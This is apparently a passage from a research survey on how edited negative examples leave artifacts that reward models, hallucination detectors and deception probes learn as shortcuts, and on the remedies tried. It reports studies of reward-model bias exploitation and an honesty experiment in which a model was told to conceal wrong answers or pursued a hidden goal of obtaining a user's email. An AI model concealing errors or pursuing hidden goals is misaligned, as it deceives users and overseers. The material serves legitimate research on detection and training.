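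Now suppose a builder inserts an error into good responses and always labels the result worse. One feature is 1 if a response contains the error, and another is 1 if it contains a trace of the editing. Both are 1 in every rejected response and 0 in every preferred one. If their weights start at zero, training on each pair lowers both by the same amount, so they stay equal. An unedited response with the same error then loses only half as many points as an edited one, and a good response with only the trace loses just as many as the unedited one. If the trace is more conspicuous, so that its feature has the value 2, its weight falls twice as fast and the trace accounts for four fifths of the difference in score.

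More pairs of the same kind would not change that split. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, prove a similar point about reward models in general. If quality and an irrelevant artifact are perfectly correlated, the preference labels can't reveal whether the artifact matters. (Their remedy includes pairing prompts with responses taken from other prompts.)

The cancellation is less exact in practice. The features come from a language model that processes the whole response, so changing one word can also alter how the model represents the unedited words. Training usually adjusts the language model as well as the weights on its features.

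Xie and colleagues draw attention to a different problem. The size of the update to the weights is

|σ(d) − 1| · ‖h_w − h_l‖,

so it depends on how far apart the two responses are as well as on how badly the model misjudged them. Take two pairs for which the first factor is 0.5. If the responses are 10 units apart in one pair and 1 unit apart in the other, the updates are 5 and 0.5. In RewardBench, a common benchmark for reward models, the reasoning pairs were the closest together and produced the weakest updates. The two responses in such a pair may differ only by one logical error.

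When edited and ordinary pairs are mixed, the edited ones may therefore influence the reward model less than an equal number of ordinary pairs would. Xie and colleagues correct for this by dividing each pair's loss by the distance between its responses. In some settings, this improved results on RewardBench's reasoning category by more than 5%. But if the edited pairs had an edit signature, the correction would presumably increase its influence too.

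### How builders make edited pairs

Some dataset builders create rejected responses by damaging good ones. POVID, a method for models that answer questions about images, adds errors to correct answers.

Other methods improve a weak response. One is CLAIR, from *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024). Llama 3 8B answers a prompt, and GPT-4 Turbo revises the answer, changing as little as possible. The revision becomes the preferred response. The researchers mention two precedents: constitutional revision, in which a language model rewrites answers to follow a written list of principles, and Meta's use of human revisions in developing Llama 3.1.

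The revisions are less minimal than described. In one example, Llama miscounts the Paris restaurants in a table. GPT-4 Turbo corrects the number from two to three, but also adds a remark about "Paris's iconic status as a culinary capital" and removes a closing question to the user. On average, a CLAIR answer and its revision share 43% of their distinct tokens, only slightly more than the 39% shared by two separate Llama answers to the same prompt.

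A third approach sets the preference label before the second response is written. In *RMBoost*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024) have a language model write one response, then ask it for a better or worse one and tell it which qualities to change, such as coverage and accuracy for a summary. This is meant to avoid the labelling errors that are common when a model has to compare two finished responses on several qualities at once.

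Shen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the second response unlike ordinary ones. They show that training on such pairs amounts to training on ordinary pairs with each example weighted by roughly

Pr(y₂ | x, y₁, l, instructions) / Pr(y₂ | x),

where y₁ and y₂ are the two responses and l is the chosen label. Suppose a stock phrase appears in 10% of deliberately worsened responses but only 1% of ordinary ones. Responses with that phrase then count about ten times as much as they should. An edit signature is a distortion of this kind.

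Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, also edit in both directions. A language model lists the qualities that should matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, then makes a good answer worse or a weak answer better on one of those qualities. The researchers accept that other attributes may change at the same time. For example, making an answer clearer may also make it longer.

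To counter this, they attach an unrelated question to some pairs of answers, including edited ones, and label each pair a tie. Neither answer addresses the new question, so the remaining differences between them should not affect the score. In the linear model above, these ties would push the weight on an edit trace towards zero. A neural network could instead learn to give all irrelevant answers similar scores and still use the trace when an answer is on topic.

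Editing in both directions also helps, as it did with Kaushik and colleagues' film reviews, though improving a text may still leave different marks from damaging it. In CLAIR, the edited response is always the preferred one, so a model could learn to favour GPT-4 Turbo's style.

### Do edited pairs train better than unrelated ones?

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compared CLAIR with three other kinds of pair, using the same 32,000 prompts each time. They trained the chatbot itself, not a separate reward model. One of their training methods was direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses the Bradley-Terry loss but replaces the score with

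r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)),

where π is the probability the chatbot gives to the response, π_ref is its value before training and β is a constant. Because a language model generates text from left to right, any opening words that the two responses share cancel exactly. The words after the first edit do not, since they follow different text.

Another method, APO-zero, explicitly raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, whereas DPO only widens the gap between them. The table gives the change in score on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, at the best of 18 checkpoints.

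| Preferred and rejected responses | DPO | APO-zero |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo's revision of Llama's answer, and the original (CLAIR) | +0.55 | +7.65 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's own answer, and Llama's answer | −5.00 | −1.70 |
| The better and worse of two Llama answers | +4.00 | +4.65 |
| The better and worse of two answers from other models | +1.10 | +0.80 |

The top two rows are the most useful comparison because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the preferred text in both. With either method, its revisions were much better training data than its independent answers. This supports the argument for cancellation, since two independent answers differ in many ways unrelated to quality, and training can exploit any of them.

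Edited pairs did not always give better results, however. With DPO, pairs of Llama's own answers did better than CLAIR on four of the paper's five performance measures. CLAIR's lead with APO-zero was also much smaller on a later version of the benchmark, at 5.95 points against 5.35. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues argue that the training method mattered because the preferred responses, GPT-4 Turbo's revisions, were often much better than anything Llama would write, so it helped to raise their probability explicitly.

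Reward models trained on edited pairs also appear to learn more than the edit. Shen and colleagues trained four kinds of reward model on RMBoost pairs and tested them on pairs from three existing datasets built without RMBoost. These models predicted preferences more accurately than those trained on other synthetic pairs. Srivastava and colleagues report gains of up to 5.4% in average accuracy on RewardBench. If these reward models had learned only to recognise editing, they would not have improved on ordinary pairs. They may still have partly learned to recognise editing, which might have lowered their scores.

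### Shortcuts from ordinary pairs

Reward models also learn shortcuts from pairs that nobody has edited. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured how much a reward model's judgement of a pair depends on having trained on it. They trained the same model on 25 overlapping subsets of a dataset, with each pair left out of five. A pair's memorisation score is

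E[p | pair in training data] − E[p | pair left out],

where p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct preference. A model that gives 0.9 after training on the pair and 0.4 otherwise has memorised much of the answer.

One of their datasets, PRISM, contains responses from 21 language models. The reward models never received the names of these models, but the strongest predictor of the memorisation scores was which model had written each response. The reward models had apparently learned that some models' responses are usually better, and had to memorise the cases where people disagreed.

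In the other dataset, one model wrote every response, so authorship could not help predict which response a user preferred. Memorisation was high for pairs from users with no more than a secondary education. Almost all these users came from a second round of recruitment, and Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models memorised how the dataset's builders had sampled users. Another explanation is that these users' preferences were harder to predict from other people's. The researchers describe their results as associations, not causal effects.

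*Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu et al., 2025) trained reward models on only the beginning of each response, which works like a partial-input baseline.

| Share of each response kept for training | RewardBench accuracy, Skywork pairs | RewardBench accuracy, RLHFlow pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All | 75.85% | 65.96% |
| 50% | 75.88% | 72.16% |
| 40% | 76.35% | 69.71% |
| 33% | not given here | 62.44% |
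| 25% | 69.92% | not given here |

The beginning of a response was therefore enough for these reward models to learn most of what they learned from the whole response. Qi and colleagues worry that alignment methods concentrate too much on the first few words. But the beginning often contains legitimate evidence, such as a refusal or the answer to a sum. As with hypothesis-only classifiers, the result also doesn't show that a reward model trained on full responses ignores what comes after the beginning.

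Truncation would have a stronger effect on edited pairs. If a builder inserts an error in the second half of a response, keeping only the first half leaves two identical texts. The reward model then gives both the same score whatever its weights are, so the gradient is zero and the model learns nothing from the pair.

### Flattery, fluff and fog

The studies of ordinary pairs can't easily separate one attribute from others that accompany it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used rewriting to isolate five attributes: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. Like Reber and colleagues, they compared two rewrites. GPT-4o exaggerated the attribute in the first, then removed it in the second.

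Four reward models and three general-purpose language models judged about 100 pairs per attribute, and three people judged each pair. The models preferred the version with the exaggerated attribute more than 60% of the time, and they disagreed with the majority of human judges 39.4% of the time. The average correlation between an attribute and preference was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. For length, the correlations were +0.67 and −0.09.

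The reward models' strong preferences weren't always mistakes. They chose the response with a list 89.5% of the time, but people also liked lists, so disagreement between the models and people was lowest for lists. Disagreement was above 50% for jargon and vagueness.

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute these preferences to imbalances in the reward models' training data. They counted the attributes in 2,500 training pairs. Their explanation fits lists, since people chose the response with a list 65.5% of the time when only one response had one. But it doesn't fit length or vagueness. People chose the longer response in slightly under half of the pairs, and when only one response was vague, they rejected it about 96% of the time, which should have taught a reward model to avoid vague responses.

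One possible explanation is that the rewriting also changed other things, such as the format. In the paper's example of vagueness, the specific answer is in paragraphs and the vague one is a bulleted list. The reward models usually favoured lists, so they may have been responding to the format. Rewriting twice would not remove this difference if GPT-4o tends to use bullet points when it writes vaguely.

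The researchers then tried to correct the reward models with more edited pairs. They took training pairs in which neither response showed an attribute, had GPT-4o add an exaggerated form of it to the rejected response, and kept the original preferred response as the winner. After fine-tuning on these pairs and some ordinary ones, the models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Average RewardBench scores hardly changed.

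Correcting length, jargon and vagueness together also worked. The reward models' preference for longer responses fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, compared with 33.7% for people. Their RewardBench score fell by about 0.9%.

GPT-4o had rewritten only the rejected responses in these new pairs, so the reward models could have learned to penalise rewritten text. That alone would not explain the improvement, because both responses in the test were rewrites and would have been penalised. But GPT-4o may leave particular marks when asked to add jargon, and a reward model could have learned to penalise those marks instead of jargon in general. A test on jargon written by people would help distinguish these possibilities.

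### Adding a bias with a few hundred edits

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, deliberately biased a reward model toward lists. They removed every pair containing lists from a dataset of at most 71,600 pairs, then added a small number of pairs in which the preferred response contained a list and the rejected one was the same response with the list removed.

Without the added pairs, the reward model chose the version with a list 51% of the time. Adding pairs equal to 0.14% of the data (at most about 100 pairs) raised this to 71.5%, and adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. For bold text, adding 0.7% raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%.

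The cancellation argument helps explain why so few pairs were enough. The responses in each added pair differed mainly in the list, so the pair affected little besides the weight on lists. The researchers had removed the other pairs that could have pushed that weight in the opposite direction, so even weak updates could add up.

The experiment also confounds the property with the edit, as datasets of edited negatives do. The version without a list was always the edited one, in both the added training pairs and the test, so a reward model could have learned to prefer unedited text. Adding lists to responses that originally had none would separate the effect of lists from the effect of editing.

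The reward models do seem to have learned something about format, because chatbots that Zhang and colleagues trained with them produced more bold text and lists. Nobody had edited those responses, so a preference for unedited text could not have caused the change.

### Has anyone isolated the edit?

Several of these studies use edited pairs for training, but others only show that reward models take shortcuts.

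| Study | Edited pairs in training? | Which response is edited? |
|---|---|---|
| D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, CLAIR | Yes | Always the preferred one |
| Shen and colleagues | Yes | Either |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Yes, with ordinary pairs | Either |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues, original reward models | No, only in the test | Both |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues, corrected reward models | Yes, with ordinary pairs | Always the rejected one |
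| Zhang and colleagues, added bias | Yes, a small share | Always the rejected one |
| Verhoeven and colleagues | No | Neither |
| Qi and colleagues | No | Neither |

None of them tests whether training on edited pairs makes a reward model respond to editing itself. The closest evidence comes from Reber and colleagues, who measured how rewriting affects the scores of existing reward models. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite them to begin with a consonant. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, although its first letter should not matter. The score stayed at −5.6 when GPT-4o rewrote the review to begin with a vowel again, so the whole increase came from GPT-4o correcting the typos without being asked.

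The effect also appeared outside the reviews with planted typos. Rewriting ordinary chatbot responses to reverse their sentiment, then rewriting them again to restore it, shifted their scores under another reward model. Ideally, the scores would have returned to their original distribution.

It is reasonable for a reward model to score text without typos higher, so this isn't a failure of the model, but it shows that an edit's side effects can change a score considerably. Side effects can also favor the rejected response. If GPT-4o fixes typos while inserting a factual error, the rejected response is tidier than the preferred one, and training on the pair would lower the reward for tidy writing.

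Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models would suit the missing test because versions exist from before and after training on edited pairs. A researcher could have GPT-4o paraphrase good responses, check that people find the paraphrases equally good, and score both sets with each version. If fine-tuning taught the reward model to penalise GPT-4o's edits, the paraphrases' scores would fall relative to the originals' after fine-tuning.

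## Which remedies work, and what do they cost?

If builders edit only the bad examples, the obvious remedy is to edit the good ones too, so that traces of editing no longer predict the label. This helps only if both kinds of edit leave the same traces. Builders can also disguise the edits in the bad examples, replace those examples with natural ones, or keep the data and change how the detector learns from it. Few of the studies that propose these remedies test them on natural errors.

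### Rewriting both classes

Zhang, Gangal and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Perturbation-Based Synthetic Data Generation in System Responses*, built a hallucination detector for chatbots that answer from supplied facts. They had GPT-4 rewrite each of 2,000 chatbot responses twice, once to make it faithful to the facts and once to add a hallucination. They trained T5-base, a small language model, on the rewrites and tested it on 312 unedited responses that people had labelled.

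The detector's macro-F1 was 0.762. The same model scored 0.702 when trained on HaluEval, where ChatGPT wrote the false answers and people wrote the true ones used in this comparison. When the researchers kept the hallucinated rewrites but used the original responses as the faithful class, the score fell to 0.683.

That drop may be a benefit of editing both classes, or it may come from wrong labels. In a hand-checked sample of 100 original responses, all labeled faithful, 59 contained a hallucination. GPT-4's rewrites, which were meant to be faithful, repaired 11 of those 59 but added a hallucination to one of the other 41, so only 51 were faithful. The detector may therefore have learned to separate GPT-4's deliberate hallucinations from everything else, including the chatbot's own hallucinations.

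GPT-4's deliberate hallucinations resembled the real ones in some ways. About 53% of them added an unsupported attribute, compared with 54% of the real ones. But 31% of the real hallucinations fitted none of the researchers' categories, compared with 5% of the deliberate ones.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Hallucinations*, encountered an edit signature while training models to describe images. They had GPT-4 correct the errors in a model's descriptions, using detailed human annotations of each image, and paired each correction with its original. The preferred description was therefore always in GPT-4's style. When they trained the model on these pairs with DPO, it became less and less fluent until it repeated the same word or sentence.

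Zhao and colleagues then had GPT-4 rewrite both descriptions in every pair, keeping the errors in only one. After this, the model assigned similar probabilities to the two classes and stayed fluent during training. They support this with plots of probability and fluency, not with a benchmark comparison of the original and rewritten datasets. The finished method reduced the share of sentences containing a hallucination only modestly, from 47.3% to 44.4% for MiniGPT-4 and from 36.7% to 34.0% for LLaVA-1.5.

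Rewriting also replaces the model's own words with GPT-4's. Peng, Yang and colleagues tested the effect of this in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025). They trained LLaVA-1.5 on 8,600 pairs of sentences it had written, then repeated the training with GPT-4's rewrites of both sentences in each pair. Before this training, 52.7% of the model's image descriptions mentioned something that wasn't in the picture. Training reduced this to 4.3% with the model's own sentences and 4.8% with the rewrites. The model scored 32.6 for general ability after training on its own sentences and 31.3 after training on the rewrites. These differences could be chance, but their small size suggests that rewriting does little harm.

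The greater risk is that the instructions "make this faithful" and "make this wrong" lead to different wording. In FN+, the language inference dataset described earlier, both classes contained edits, but those in one class were clumsier. Zhang and colleagues' rewrites could have a similar problem. To check, one could train a word-count classifier on the rewrites without the supplied facts. If it could distinguish the classes, the two instructions had affected the wording differently.

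### Matching the style of real text

Rewriting good text can spoil it, so some dataset builders leave the good examples alone and try to make the bad ones resemble them. In *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection* (Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024), a language model reads genuine responses in batches and lists features of their style, such as length and tone. It merges the lists until only a few guidelines remain. Given a second prompt, the model follows these guidelines to write three hallucinated responses for each kind of error, and a judge, also a language model, picks the most convincing.

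The resulting hallucinations were on average 7% to 12% closer to the genuine responses than hallucinations made without the guidelines, by three measures of distance between collections of text. The effect on detectors was mixed. The table gives the detectors' F1 scores on hallucinations from language models that had not produced the training data, and on conversations from other datasets.

| Training data | Other generators | Other datasets |
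|---|---|---|
| Style-matched, one generator | 0.846 | 0.867 |
| Not style-matched, one generator | 0.867 | 0.824 |
| Style-matched, several generators mixed | 0.878 | 0.858 |

Style matching helped the detector transfer to other datasets but not to other generators. Mixing the generators helped more with transfer to other generators. These scores may be less impressive than they look. Each training set had three hallucinated responses for every genuine one. If the test sets had the same mix and F1 refers to the hallucinated class, a detector that called everything hallucinated would score 0.857.

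All the test hallucinations came from the same procedure, so the study doesn't show how the detectors would do on natural ones. A language model also wrote every hallucinated response, while the genuine ones all came from the original dataset. The guidelines reduce the stylistic difference, but a detector can still use any pattern in the model's output that they don't cover.

Style matching also can't make up for kinds of error that are missing from the training data. On one dataset, a detector scored 0.858 on responses that confused one entity with another, but only 0.451 when Xie and colleagues left that kind of error out of training. Mixing generators made the drop much smaller, from 0.829 to 0.762.

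### Filtering out the easy examples

A style guide covers only the giveaways that somebody thought to describe. Adversarial filtering instead trains classifiers to find them. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *SWAG*, a set of 113,000 questions that each give the start of a video caption and ask which of four endings comes next. The right ending is usually the real one, and a language model wrote the wrong ones. The method works the same way for edited text as for generated text.

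1. Generate far more wrong endings than needed, in this case 1,023 per caption, and pick a few at random.
2. Train a classifier on 80% of the captions to tell real endings from generated ones.
3. On the other 20%, replace generated endings that the classifier recognises with ones it finds more convincing.
4. Split the captions again at random and repeat until the classifier's accuracy stops falling.

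The classifier combined four simple models of style, based on features such as length, probability and common words. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Within months, BERT scored 86.7% on the finished dataset.

In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) trained and tested BERT on SWAG's endings alone, and it still scored 74.8%. It scored 60.4% when they also shuffled the words in each ending. Guessing would score 25%. SWAG's filter had removed the traces that its four simple models could detect, but BERT could detect others.

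Using BERT as the filter didn't solve the problem. When SWAG's language model wrote the wrong endings, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%, however many replacements the filter tried. When GPT, a better generator, wrote them, accuracy fell below 30%. Filtering can only choose among the candidates it has, so it fails when nearly all of them contain the trace. It would fail, for example, if a script made statements false only by adding "not".

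For the new dataset, Zellers and colleagues used GPT's endings and added longer passages from how-to articles. BERT scored 47.3% and people 95.6%. But the filter had also tended to keep wrong endings that were reasonable. After filtering, people got only 60% of the video questions right, and workers replaced the reasonable endings over several rounds to raise this to 94%. Filtering a dataset of edited falsehoods could similarly keep edits that had failed to make the statement false, because a good classifier would find those the hardest to recognise.

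Later models used cues that BERT did not. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) removed the context from HellaSwag's questions and had models choose the ending with the highest average log probability per token. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 was right 65% of the time without the context and 87% with it. Across models, about 68% of choices stayed the same when the context was removed.

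Bad writing may be one of the cues. Gemini 2.5 Flash found language errors in 24.1% of the right endings and in 68.6% of the sets of wrong endings. Each set contains three endings, so if errors occur independently, about 32% of individual wrong endings contain one, which is much closer to the rate for right endings. Models may also use knowledge, rather than an artifact of the writing, to recognise an ending as absurd without the context.

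### Natural and on-policy negatives

Dataset builders don't need to disguise edited negatives if they can get natural ones. Peng and colleagues got theirs by having the model write several possible next sentences for an image description. Two object-recognition programs checked whether each object mentioned was in the picture, and the researchers discarded cases where the programs disagreed. They then paired an accurate sentence with a hallucinated one that continued the same description. *HII-DPO* (2026) similarly gets close to minimal pairs without editing, by using responses from the model under study that share an opening and diverge at one sentence.

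Such pairs can still contain shortcuts. A sentence that mentions five objects is more likely to include a missing one than a sentence that mentions two, so longer sentences will more often count as hallucinated. The recognition programs also make mistakes, and a model can learn those along with the real errors.

The best evidence on mixing natural and edited data comes from combining these two projects' pairs. When Peng and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on Zhao and colleagues' GPT-4-rewritten pairs, 37.0% of its responses contained a hallucinated object. Adding 6,000 of their own natural pairs reduced this to 8.0%. But the second model also had more training data, and 8,600 natural pairs alone had given 4.3%. The natural pairs clearly helped, but the rewritten ones may have added little. The experiment also tested a model that describes images, and a detector might respond differently. In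 fact-checking, adding VitaminC's real revisions improved accuracy on other real revisions and lowered it on FEVER by less than a point.

Off-policy negatives worked better than on-policy ones in a 2026 experiment on honesty training by Chaurasia, Tan and Li. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short conversations where the assistant answers a factual question, the user asks whether it lied, and it admits any error. Beforehand, they sampled ten of the model's answers to each question. The on-policy version used wrong answers that appeared in those samples, while the off-policy version used wrong options the model had never chosen. The questions and the wording were otherwise the same.

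The researchers then prefilled right or wrong answers and told the model to argue for them and conceal any mistake. After off-policy training, the model confessed 48 percentage points more often when the answer was wrong than when it was right. After on-policy training, the difference was 5 points, about the same as with no training. The off-policy model was also much better at admitting a hidden goal, such as obtaining a user's email address while acting as a tutor.

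Off-policy training made the model much less reliable, though. On factual questions that the original model could answer, the off-policy model was wrong 48% of the time, compared with 11% for the on-policy model. The researchers attribute this to the training conversations, which taught the model to give wrong answers as well as to confess to them. They conclude that the off-policy method is suitable for auditing a model but not for training one that people will use.

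The concealment test somewhat favours off-policy training, because its wrong answers were supplied from outside, as they were in that training. But the tutor pursued its hidden goal in its own words, so this similarity can't explain the whole result. Chaurasia and colleagues also considered whether on-policy training failed because the model believed its own mistakes, but training on mistakes it rarely made worked no better than training on mistakes it made often. The model might also have learned to reject only its own answers, but both models rejected 89% of wrong answers from elsewhere.

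The experiment trained one model to confess rather than training a detector, and it mostly used one training run per version. Its result is still a reason to test on-policy data before paying for it, especially since Hopkins and colleagues' detectors, which learned from models' own lies, also transferred poorly.

### Training against a weaker model

Builders who can't change the data can change the training. *Product of experts* uses a weak model to absorb the shortcuts so that the main model has less reason to learn them. In *Learning from Others' Mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020), the weak model is TinyBERT, which has 4 million parameters, and the main one is BERT, which has 110 million. The researchers first train the weak model on the dataset in the ordinary way and freeze it. They then train the main model on the combined prediction

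p(j | x) ∝ p_weak(j | x) · p_main(j | x),

where j is a label. This is the same as adding the two models' scores, e_j = w_j + m_j, before converting them to probabilities. After training, they discard the weak model.

With two labels and one score per model, where a positive score favours the correct label, the size of the update to the main model's score m is

1 − σ(m + w),

where w is the weak model's score. Suppose the main model is undecided, so m = 0. If the weak model is confidently right (w = 3), the update is 0.05. If the weak model is undecided, it is 0.5, and if it is confidently wrong (w = −3), it is 0.95. An example where the shortcut misleads the weak model therefore counts about 20 times as much as one where the shortcut works.

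The method doesn't require anyone to identify the shortcut. Sanh and colleagues examined 1,000 language inference examples that TinyBERT got confidently wrong. In 43% of them, it predicted "contradiction" for a hypothesis containing a negation, and in another 43% it predicted "entailment" for two sentences that shared many words. Researchers had already identified both shortcuts by hand.

On FEVER, the main model improved on Schuster and colleagues' symmetric test set, where the claim alone doesn't reveal the label, but got worse on ordinary claims.

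| Training | Ordinary development set | Symmetric set |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary training | 85.6% | 55.1% |
| BERT, product of experts | 82.0% | 60.0% |
| BERT, both losses combined | 85.3% | 57.9% |
| TinyBERT alone | 69.4% | 43.1% |

The product-of-experts loss raised the score on the symmetric set by 4.8 points but lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.6 points. Adding the ordinary loss to it kept more than half of the gain and nearly all of the ordinary accuracy. These figures are averages over six runs. The product-of-experts score on the symmetric set had a standard deviation of 3.3 points, so a single run could easily show no benefit.

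Product of experts also needs examples where the shortcut fails. To test this, the researchers put a prefix that usually revealed the label in front of 20,000 hypotheses. When the prefix was right for at least 60% of the examples, product of experts held up better than ordinary training. As the figure approached 100%, product of experts failed too, because the prefix was wrong in almost none of the examples. This is a serious limitation for datasets of edited negatives. The method can reduce reliance on a single cue such as "not", because that cue sometimes points to the wrong label. But if every false text is edited and no true one is, a weak model that recognised editing would be right every time, leaving the main model almost nothing to learn.

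The 2026 SNLI experiment in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* reports a much lower cost. Accuracy fell only from 89.3% to 89.1%, while agreement with a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.9% to 45.0%. Despite the title, the method doesn't multiply predictions. It gives each example a weight of

1 / (c^1.5 + ε),

where c is the hypothesis-only model's confidence in its preferred label and ε is a small constant. The weight is low whenever that model is confident, even if it is wrong. The method therefore plays down the examples that contradict the shortcut, which true product of experts emphasises.

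The figures are also hard to reconcile. The paper gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as both 57.7% and 45.8%. At 57.7%, that model would have to agree with a main model with 89.1% accuracy at least 46.8% of the time, but the reported agreement is 45.0%. On 150 examples with negation and many shared words, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 82.7%, a difference of about six examples. The small loss of accuracy may be real, but it is weak evidence that removing a shortcut does little harm to performance.

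### Reusing responses across prompts

For reward models, Liu and colleagues' method, RRM, changes the training pairs without anyone having to name the artifact. It starts from a causal diagram in which the prompt X and the two responses Y₁ and Y₂ determine S, how much better one response serves the prompt. The responses alone determine A, the artifacts, such as length or a stock opening phrase. The preference label C should depend on S and not on A. Ordinary pairs can't show whether A influences C, because both responses always answer the prompt.

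The researchers therefore shuffle the dataset and pair each prompt with responses to other prompts, following three rules.

- If both responses were written for the prompt, the original preference stands.
- If only one was, that one wins, even if people had originally rejected it.
- If neither was, the pair is a tie.

A bold heading or a stock phrase now appears in losing and tied responses as well as winning ones. The shuffling produces 14 new examples for each original. The researchers kept only those that an ordinary reward model judged inaccurately, which increased the training set from 700,000 to 2.4 million examples. Here are the resulting accuracies on RewardBench.

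| Category | Ordinary reward model | RRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.8% | 96.5% |
| Difficult chat | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| Safety | 78.5% | 83.9% |
| Reasoning | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| Average | 80.6% | 84.2% |

A chatbot trained with RRM also wrote shorter answers than one trained with the ordinary reward model, averaging 1,723 characters instead of 2,416. Its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 was 52.5%, compared with 33.5% for the other chatbot.

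In another test, the researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the preferred responses in the training data. They then used RRM and the ordinary reward model to each pick the best of 8 or 64 answers, some of which began with the phrase. RRM picked answers with the phrase less often.

An edit signature would be harder to remove than this phrase. Suppose every rejected response contains an inserted error. The new pairs would teach the reward model to prefer an edited answer to the right question over an unedited answer to the wrong one, but the edited response would still lose whenever both were written for the prompt. As with Srivastava and colleagues' tied pairs, a neural network could keep using the edit signature for on-topic answers. Liu and colleagues argue that their new pairs remove any influence of A on C, but that holds only if the network treats both kinds of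 pair the same way.

### What a remedy misses and what it removes

A remedy that targets one known artifact makes the label independent of that artifact only. Balancing the telltale phrases in FEVER recovered little of the accuracy BERT had lost on the symmetric set, and SWAG's filter left in the cues that BERT used. Adding forced opposites to deception training data, so that truth and compliance conflict, fixed the compliance problem it was designed to fix, but the same detectors may have other weaknesses that nobody has tested.

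Targeting a specific artifact can still be the better choice when the builder knows what it is. On FEVER, Sanh and colleagues cite an earlier version of product of experts by Mahabadi and colleagues, whose weak model was built to capture a known bias. This version raised accuracy on the symmetric set from 56.5% to 66.3% and lowered ordinary accuracy by only 1.5 points, a better trade-off than TinyBERT's. The results for reward models are closer. Liu and colleagues compared RRM with ODIN, which corrects only for length. RRM had the higher length-adjusted win rate, 52.5% to 48.3%, but ODIN scored slightly higher on a test of multi-turn conversation, 8.39 to 8.31.

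General remedies have the opposite weakness, because they can remove information the detector needs. In the FEVER results, TinyBERT was right about 69% of ordinary claims, and some of that success presumably came from real evidence. Product of experts discourages the main model from learning whatever the weak model has learned, whether or not it is a shortcut. When Sanh and colleagues used a weak model with 41 million parameters on a language inference dataset, the main model's accuracy fell to 28%, below the 33% expected from guessing. The main model had learned to predict the opposite of what the word-overlap shortcut suggests, so it scored 97% on examples designed to defeat the shortcut and 3% on examples where the shortcut gave the right answer.

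RRM may lose information for a similar reason. Its diagram treats anything that depends only on the responses as an artifact, but a mistake in arithmetic is a mistake whatever the prompt was. When two answers to a different question form a tie, the reward model learns to ignore the fact that one of them adds up correctly. This could explain the four-point drop in reasoning. (Liu and colleagues suggest instead that artifacts affect mathematics and code less, so there was less to gain.)

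The same thing can happen when a researcher removes a direction from a probe's activations. Suppose the directions for editing and falsehood have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Removing the editing direction leaves √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8 of the length of the falsehood direction, so the distance between the average activations for true and false statements shrinks by a fifth. If the two directions were identical, nothing would remain. Label-preserving edits and natural negatives avoid this problem because they add the missing evidence about which feature matters without removing information the detector could use.

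### A procedure for builders

The steps below are ordered roughly from cheapest to most expensive. The prices come from Zhang and colleagues, who in 2024 paid 0.8 cents for each GPT-4 rewrite and 20 cents for each human label.

1. Record how each example came about, including the original text, the kind of edit, the instruction and who or what carried it out. This costs almost nothing, and the later checks depend on it.
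2. Train crude classifiers on length, word counts and average token probability, and on inputs with the prompt or evidence missing. This usually takes minutes. For multiple-choice questions, Chizhov and colleagues offer a package called BenCheck that automates similar checks. If a crude classifier does well, find out which features it uses and change the generation process before making more data.
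3. For each kind of falsifying edit, make a label-preserving edit of the same kind and size. If a model does the editing, put both classes through it. Rewriting 1,000 texts both ways would cost about $16. Use several editing models and many kinds of edit, since variety has generally helped more than volume.
4. Have people check a random sample from each class. Checking 200 texts would cost about $40, and would have revealed that half of Zhang and colleagues' "faithful" rewrites were not faithful. Then run the crude classifiers again, because the new edits may have introduced new cues.
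5. Collect natural examples for testing and keep them out of training. With 400 of them, an accuracy of about 80% would be uncertain by 4 points either way. Labelling 400 chatbot responses would cost $80, but the cost rises steeply when the unwanted class is rare. If one response in a hundred were a lie, finding 100 lies would take about 10,000 labels, or $2,000, and judging a lie is harder than checking a response against a list of facts.
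6. If the detector does much worse on the natural examples, try filtering the data or training with product of experts. Use part of the natural set to choose between methods and the rest for the final score. Filter with classifiers that see only style, so that they don't discard the clearest falsehoods, and test the result with a stronger classifier that took no part in the filtering.
7. Add natural or on-policy negatives to the training data. This is the most expensive step, because somebody has to find and label enough of them to train on, and on-policy examples need replacing whenever the monitored model changes. Train once with them and once without, on the same number of examples, since Chaurasia and colleagues' on-policy data made their model's honesty transfer less well.
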